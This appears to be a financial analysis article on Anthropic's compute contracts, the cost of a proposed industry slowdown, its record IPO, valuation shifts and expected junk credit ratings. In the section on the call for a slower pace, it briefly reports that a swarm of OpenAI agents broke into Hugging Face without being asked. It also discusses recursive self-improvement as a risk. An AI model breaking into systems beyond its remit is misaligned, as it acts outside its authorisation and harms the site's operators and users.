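Anthropic could also survive if its revenue growth came a year later than expected. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for twelve months, the company would take in $67.8 billion, owe suppliers $70.7 billion and spend about $23 billion on everything else. The shortfall of about $26 billion would be a fifth of the cash and short-term investments it held on September 30.

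A longer delay would be more dangerous. Amodei told Patel that being wrong by a couple of years could be "ruinous", and the payments average $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. He seems to have already had spending on this scale in mind when they spoke. When Patel guessed that Anthropic might be paying $100 billion a year for compute by 2027 or 2028, Amodei declined to give exact numbers but said Patel's were too small.

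### The call for a slower pace

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the work further. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

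He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

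Anthropic had been asking for ways to slow AI development while it was buying more computing power. In June, its co-founder Jack Clark compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). On June 10, Amodei renewed his argument that governments should be able to block frontier systems they judge too dangerous. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) notes that on the same day, Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom presented their plan to finance about $35 billion of chips for Anthropic. In July, Amodei was one of more than 1,200 AI company employees who asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if necessary, Fortune (2026) reports.

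The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that most people realise there is too much money at stake for the industry to simply stop. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know they were only trying to shape regulation in their favour or influence the election.

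The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) asked how investors "eager for margins and profits" would react. In an interview released the same day as the essay, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic listed its shares ten weeks later.

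### What a slowdown would cost

Most of Anthropic's payments would stay the same if it slowed down. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety work. A harsh test of whether Anthropic could afford the delay is to assume that its revenue stops growing for a year or two and then grows by 50% a year.

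| Growth of 50% a year begins | Revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | Share taken by the $451.6 billion of payments | Left after payments and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $810 billion | 56% | $262 billion |
| After one year | $549 billion | 82% | $1 billion |
| After two years | $398 billion | 114% | –$150 billion |

In the last column, other operating costs stay at their third-quarter level, which adds up to about $96 billion over the period. A one-year delay would use up almost everything Anthropic could otherwise save or spend on new projects. A two-year delay would use about $150 billion of the $214 billion to $220 billion that Anthropic would have had after a share sale on the November 17 terms. Anthropic could still pay its suppliers but would have much less money for its next models. Google could also defer some of its promised funding.

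The test is harsh because revenue can grow even when models improve slowly. In February, Amodei expected businesses to take years to make full use of a new technology, so they may still find many more uses for today's Claude.

Whether customers stay depends mostly on Anthropic's rivals. If OpenAI and Google slowed down too, customers wouldn't have a much better model to switch to. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it could lose customers while its bills stayed the same. Amodei told Patel that a company can't simply serve its existing models, because it will fall behind and lose demand. The contracts therefore give Anthropic a strong financial reason to slow down only when others do.

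Amodei argues that even a joint slowdown has a limit, because if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them.

### Using the chips for something else

Anthropic has promised to pay for computing capacity, but the published accounts of its contracts don't mention any requirement to train larger models with it. The company could use more of its chips to serve customers instead. Amodei has argued that this can make business sense. If the hypothetical company in his example raised research from 50% to 70% of its compute, he said, the extra $20 billion would improve its next model only a little and might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

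But Anthropic would need far more demand to move much of its research compute to customers. In the first half of 2026, it spent about $6.5 billion on compute for purposes other than serving them. At 15 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, moving half of that to customers would have required about $22 billion of additional sales in six months, more than Anthropic's total revenue for the period. Lower prices could attract more use, but each chip would bring in less revenue. Anthropic could also use the chips for safety research, as Amodei wants, though this would bring in no money directly.

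Anthropic could be out of its SpaceX agreements by the end of May 2027, which would save up to $3.1 billion a month. But SpaceX develops its own AI models and could train them on the returned chips, or rent the chips to another developer, so AI development as a whole might not slow down even though Anthropic would. Anthropic might do more for safety by keeping the chips and using them for customers or safety tests, although that would cost more.

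### Who could decide to slow down

Anthropic's legal form allows it to give up profit. The company states on the cover of its S-1 that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Outside shareholders would also find it hard to force the company to speed up. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally appoint and remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. In practice, the decision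 to slow down would probably rest with Amodei and his co-founders.

Google and Broadcom can enforce their contracts with Anthropic regardless of the purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic has not published its cloud contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether a pause required by law would excuse it from the minimum payments.

### What Anthropic told investors

Mowshowitz concludes from the public S-1 that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own. It will accept the embedded evaluators but wants any further slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

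He also concludes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks before the filing, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A company that depends on recursive self-improvement could still pursue it carefully, but that dependence is hard to reconcile with "if at all".

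Anthropic already relies heavily on Claude to build its products. According to Quartz, the company said in June that Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Anthropic might lose some of that speed under strict limits on AI doing AI research.

The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026) points out a similar tension in the September draft. Anthropic argued that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, although more powerful AI is more likely to behave in unexpected or dangerous ways. Nearly a third of the document covered risks, more than twice the space given to describing the business. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry, told the reporters that companies going public in the dotcom boom "could promise big, safe growth", while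 AI companies call their own product dangerous.

The argument for more computing power is reasonable up to a point, since researchers can learn more about the risks of advanced systems by studying them. But the same argument supports almost any purchase of computing power, so it doesn't help investors or the public judge how much is too much.

### A wait of 14 days and a delay of six weeks

Anthropic took its first voluntary steps to slow down on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Parekh reports that Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually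 longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

About $8 billion of Anthropic's commitments would fall due in an average six weeks of the coming year. The company was evidently willing to delay a major training run despite bills of that size, probably because it could use the chips for other work. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not seem alarmed, though they may have thought the steps too small to affect revenue.

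Some critics thought the same. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

Amodei wants the law to require a 60-to-90-day wait for each model generation. Over six generations, that would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he hopes for. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to the newest model, and researchers could keep working with older ones during the wait.

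Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. In February, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei had admitted the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

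The contracts would matter much more in a longer slowdown. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that companies should pause their research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. If a pause kept revenue flat until the end of 2030, Anthropic would run out of money unless it got out of some contracts, cut other costs or persuaded its suppliers to accept less.

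## Did the gap damage Anthropic's share sale?

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its computing costs. On November 18, 2026, the company priced 980 million shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market debut. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion discussed in August, but most of that drop came before The Wall Street Journal reported the $750 billion in future computing costs. Lenders have been harder to persuade. Within days of the listing, fund managers expected the big rating agencies to class Anthropic's debt as junk.

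### A warning on October 19

*Anthropic's IPO dreams may be eclipsed by the cloud* (Olson, 2026) appeared in Singapore's Business Times the day before the Journal's report. It argues that AI models are getting more expensive to build while the price of using them falls, and that AI companies' revenue growth is impressive but slowing. Olson thinks power is moving to Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which control the infrastructure and the customer relationships. They can profit whether a business uses Claude, an older version of ChatGPT or a cheaper Chinese model, while Anthropic needs the business to choose Claude. The three companies' shares had risen by an average of 10% since the start of 2026. Olson doesn't claim that a bubble is about to burst.

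The column's subheading mentions a "yawning gap" between Anthropic's revenue and its capex. Anthropic has little capex of its own, so "capex" here presumably means its computing costs.

Anthropic's November figures support much of this, since its growth slowed in the third quarter, it cut prices, and compute took a larger share of revenue. But the cloud companies care more about Claude's success than Olson suggests. Anthropic's minimum payments make up about a fifth of the signed orders at both Amazon and Google, and both companies own large stakes in Anthropic.

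### The sceptics

The research firm New Constructs made the most detailed case against the price. *Anthropic's $2tn IPO bet divides analysts* (Mawson, 2026) reports the firm's October 6 estimate that a $2 trillion valuation would require about $3.6 trillion of revenue by 2035. That is more than four times Amazon's current annual sales. New Constructs also estimated what the shares would be worth if Anthropic grew elevenfold in 2026, doubled in 2027 and then slowed.

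| Growth per year from 2028 | Revenue in 2035 | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| About 56% | $3.6 trillion | $2 trillion |
| 36% | About $1.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 20% | About $430 billion | $144 billion |

(The 56% and the two lower revenue figures are calculated from New Constructs' assumptions, on the premise that all three cases share the same start.)

Goldman Sachs forecast that Anthropic's revenue would reach $685 billion in 2030, far more than the roughly $385 billion it would reach that year by growing 56% a year. If Anthropic met that forecast, its growth could then slow to 39% a year and revenue would still reach $3.6 trillion. But Goldman was helping to sell the shares, and 39% a year would be extraordinary for a company of that size.

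New Constructs also warned about Anthropic's dependence on two large customers in 2025. This risk has shrunk, since no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Another doubt concerned the spending plans themselves, which an analyst quoted in the headline of Dina's October 21 article called "highly uncertain". The description was fair, because a fifth of the $750 billion was still under negotiation. Anthropic addressed part of this doubt on November 2 by publishing its own total, but some of the contracts behind that total remain uncertain. In a note on the day of the listing, the technology analyst Nick Patience wrote that Anthropic may end its $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a lease deadline. Up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has not yet found. If both contracts fell through, Anthropic's bill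 would shrink by about 9%, but it would have to find the capacity elsewhere.

A second Business Times commentary, *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), pointed to the warnings in the public S-1. Buyers could have heard a similar warning from Goldman, the bank selling them the shares, which didn't expect positive free cash flow until 2030.

### The supporters

Kepler, a company that analyses business data, thought Anthropic's costs were starting to fall relative to its revenue, because compute took a much smaller share of revenue in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. That was accurate on October 27, but within a week the November amendment showed that the share rose again in the third quarter.

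AG Dillon, a firm that tracks the value of private companies, expected Anthropic to prioritize securing computing power, even at the risk of buying too much. "We think over-building is now the correct error to make," it wrote. It argued that Anthropic had the better model for much of 2025 but lost ground to OpenAI because it ran short of computing power.

A November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, supports the first half of that argument. In the previous 30 days, usage limits had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Anthropic is probably losing sales for lack of chips. But the survey covers one month of 2026, while the contracts run into the 2030s, and customers who keep hitting limits may move to a rival before the new chips arrive. Amodei's point that a large enough order could bankrupt the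 company is also a reason not to over-build.

Sharechat's *Anthropic asks investors to trust it won't do evil*, a New Zealand commentary from November 2, argued that Anthropic will be in a "plum position" to benefit if it is even half right about the problems AI can solve. But even if Anthropic is right, competition could pass most of the benefit on to customers.

### The sell-off of October 30

The Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, fell 3.5% on Friday, October 30. That day, the Financial Times reported that Blackstone, the anchor investor in the $63 billion chip deal, had lowered its expectations for Anthropic's credit rating. For months Blackstone had told its partners to expect an investment-grade rating by the end of the year. After guidance from the rating agencies, it told them that a rating in the BB range or higher was more likely.

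On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, BBB– is the lowest investment-grade rating. Anything from BB+ down is speculative, or "junk". Many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold only limited amounts of junk debt, so a junk-rated company has fewer possible lenders and pays more interest.

The market had already dropped a long way before the report about Anthropic appeared, after results from Amazon and Intel increased doubts about the AI boom, according to *“黑色星期五”的导火索* by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). The report can explain only the last part of the decline, when technology shares reached their lowest point of the day, though Kevin Paffrath, who runs the YouTube finance channel Meet Kevin, blamed it for the fall.

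Paffrath also calculated that the commitments would swallow 17 years of profit:

1. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, and he assumed it would raise $100 billion from the listing, which makes $231 billion.
2. Subtracting that from $800 billion of commitments leaves $569 billion.
3. With $80 billion of revenue a year and a net margin of 40%, Anthropic would earn $32 billion a year.
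4. Dividing $569 billion by $32 billion gives between 17 and 18 years.

The calculation counts Anthropic's computing costs twice. Suppose the forecasting firm takes in $200,000 a year, spends $120,000, including $40,000 on its cloud contract, and keeps $80,000. The ten-year contract costs $400,000, or five years of profit, but the firm doesn't need to pay for it out of profit because it has already subtracted each year's $40,000.

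Paffrath's 40% margin is too high. On revenue of $80 billion, it would leave $48 billion for all costs, but Anthropic owes $70.7 billion on its commitments in the first twelve months. Paffrath still expected revenue to grow faster than investors thought, and he called the fall a chance to buy.

### From $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion

The lower valuation is usually compared with $2 trillion, which was reported in August as Anthropic's target. Nobody had bought shares at that valuation, and it would have required investors to pay much more for each dollar of revenue than they had in May.

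| Date (2026) | Valuation | Where it comes from | Multiple of annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $965 billion | Funding round | 20 |
| August | $2 trillion | Reported target | 31 |
| October 19 | $1.55 trillion | Trading in private shares, from AG Dillon | 19 |
| November 18 | $1.5 trillion | Offer price | 19 |
| November 19 | $1.75 trillion | End of first day | 22 |
| December 4 | About $2.2 trillion | Share price about 45% above the offer | 27 |

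(The multiples from October on use Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for the end of October.)

At the offer price, investors paid about the same multiple as in May. Fortune (2026) calculated in August that Anthropic would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to justify a $2 trillion valuation at the multiples typical of the Nasdaq 100. The same method gives $44 billion to $60 billion for a $1.5 trillion valuation. That is still close to the operating profit Goldman does not expect until 2030.

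The timing of the valuations is the best evidence of whether compute costs hurt the share sale. AG Dillon's $1.55 trillion valuation dates from October 19, the day before the Journal's report. Over the next month, the published total for compute costs rose from $518 billion to $900.9 billion, and headlines such as *Anthropic's IPO spotlight falls on its potential US$750 billion AI compute tab* (Li, 2026) presented the bill as central to the listing. Yet the offer price valued the company only about 3% lower. The comparison is rough because private shares trade thinly, but it suggests the new totals did little damage.

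Investors knew about the $518 billion from late September, and some may have lowered their valuations then. Slower growth is a likelier cause of most of the drop. Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter revenue on October 14, five days before AG Dillon's estimate, and Wallstreetcn reports that it fell short of the most optimistic expectations. Valuations are very sensitive to expected growth. In New Constructs' figures, cutting expected growth from 56% to 36% a year removes $900 billion, so a cut of roughly ten percentage points would remove $500 billion.

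But growth and compute costs can't be completely separated, because a slowdown does more harm to a company that has signed these contracts. The company can easily pay for them if revenue grows by 50% a year, but they become dangerous if revenue grows by only 20%.

The wider market was also weak. Chipmakers and cloud companies had come under pressure over their valuations and the cost of AI infrastructure, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left suddenly on November 12. Kang (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, called the listing a test of whether investors still had an appetite for AI. The Nasdaq 100 lost 2.7% in the week before the pricing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* (2026). A market fall of that size could explain all of the small decline after October 19, but it could hardly explain a drop of a quarter from $2 trillion.

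### The sale and its first two weeks

Anthropic and its seven co-founders first offered 825 million shares. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many. Anthropic raised the price and increased the number of shares by about 19%, which a company worried about demand would not have done.

The orders exaggerate demand, however. When a sale is this popular, investors expect to receive only part of what they order, so a fund that wants 100 shares might order 700. The rise in the price is better evidence of demand, because buyers paid the higher price.

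Reuters had reported that the listing could raise $100 billion or more. The public offering raised less, but a $26 billion private placement brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). About $10 billion of the placement came from Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic rents, and Google also planned to take part. These suppliers gain from Anthropic's spending on compute, so their investment is weaker evidence that the shares appeal to ordinary investors.

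The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the shares rose 17% on the first day. The banks had, if anything, underestimated demand. If Anthropic and its co-founders had sold all 980 million shares at that day's closing price, they would have raised about $14 billion more.

Trading after that was erratic. The price reached $111, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, before investors took profits, according to the finance professor Angel Zhong in *Was Anthropic’s record US$81 billion listing a vote of confidence in AI?* (2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week of the listing, according to Terrats (2026) in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*. By December 4 they were at around $120, about 45% above that low, according to another Fortune article.

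The shares therefore lost at least a quarter of their value and then more than regained it in about two weeks. Nothing reported about Anthropic's contracts changed nearly that much in the same period, so the share price is a poor guide to whether the company can pay for them. But the price is evidence against the idea that the compute bill discouraged investors. On December 4, more than three weeks after learning of the $900.9 billion, they valued Anthropic at more than the $2 trillion that had seemed out of reach in October.

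### What the sale did for the bills

The sale made Anthropic better able to pay its computing costs, because it raised more cash than the November 17 terms would have. If the co-founders sold the 23.6 million shares that existing shareholders were to sell under those terms, Anthropic itself sold about 956 million. The table shows the effect in the harsh case, where revenue stays at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030.

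| | Terms of November 17 | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments on September 30 | $132 billion | $132 billion |
| Anthropic's share of the public offering | $56–62 billion | About $79 billion |
| Private placement | $26 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $214–220 billion | About $237 billion |
| Shortfall to the end of 2030 with flat revenue | $260 billion | $260 billion |
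| Still missing | $40–45 billion | About $23 billion |

(Bank fees would reduce the proceeds slightly, and up to $10 billion of the placement may replace money that Google had already promised.)

Strong demand cut the missing amount roughly in half. The later rise in the share price to $120 brought Anthropic no money directly, because investors were trading shares it had already sold. A high price would help if Anthropic needed to sell more shares, since it could raise $20 billion by issuing about 167 million at $120 instead of about 240 million at $83. But it would need the money most in a slump, when its share price would probably be low.

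### Ratings and coverage since the listing

Investors can want a company's shares even when its debt is junk. Suppose the forecasting firm has an 80% chance of being worth $1 million in a year and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. Investors might pay close to $800,000 for all its shares, because the possible gain would make up for the risk. Someone who lends the firm $100,000 for the year doesn't share in that gain, and would have to charge 25% interest to break even on average.

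*OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that bankers for both companies had been pressing for quick investment-grade ratings since at least early September. In June, the agency KBRA had rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, with a stable outlook. Anthropic had not made the rating public, but the Financial Times revealed it in October, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026) and Wallstreetcn.

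KBRA based its judgment on little information. It had Anthropic's revenue, operating income and second-quarter forecast, but not its free cash flow, and it used a risk score instead of a full financial model. It also did not see the detailed terms of the notes, worth up to $42 billion, that Anthropic could issue to Broadcom. The missing information could support a more or less favorable judgment. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, above the forecast of $10.9 billion, but the company has since signed far more contracts.

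Moody's, S&P and Fitch matter more to lenders, and none had rated Anthropic by the start of November. After the listing, The Wall Street Journal reported that Wall Street expected them to give it a junk rating, according to the German summary *Anthropic-Schulden* (Seyfferth, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reports that fund managers expect a BB rating. International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) links the worry to borrowing costs and to whether Anthropic can generate enough cash to keep expanding.

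The agencies could still surprise investors. SpaceX, which also spends heavily on AI, has investment-grade ratings from all three, and Paffrath thinks this may be because it earns money from rockets and satellite internet. Anthropic has no second business of that kind, but it has more than $200 billion in cash after the sale, which makes a missed payment in the next year or two very unlikely. However, its commitments run until 2045, and lenders in a five-year chip deal need to be confident that it can pay through 2030.

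Anthropic could afford a junk rating, though it would be expensive. In the first chip deal, lenders who relied mainly on Anthropic charged 2.75 percentage points more than those with Broadcom's backing. On $100 billion of borrowing, that difference would cost $2.75 billion a year, or about 4% of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The greater risk is that too few lenders would hold that much junk debt. Demand for some junk debt is already weak. Patience notes that unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI chips, yield around 15%.

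Analysts at the banks that ran the sale have not yet published their views on the shares. They customarily wait 25 days after a listing, which for Anthropic means mid-December, and their first reports are usually favourable. Anthropic's first quarterly report as a public company should be more informative. Patience expects it to show how much of the roughly $70 billion of computing due over the next twelve months is already in service.
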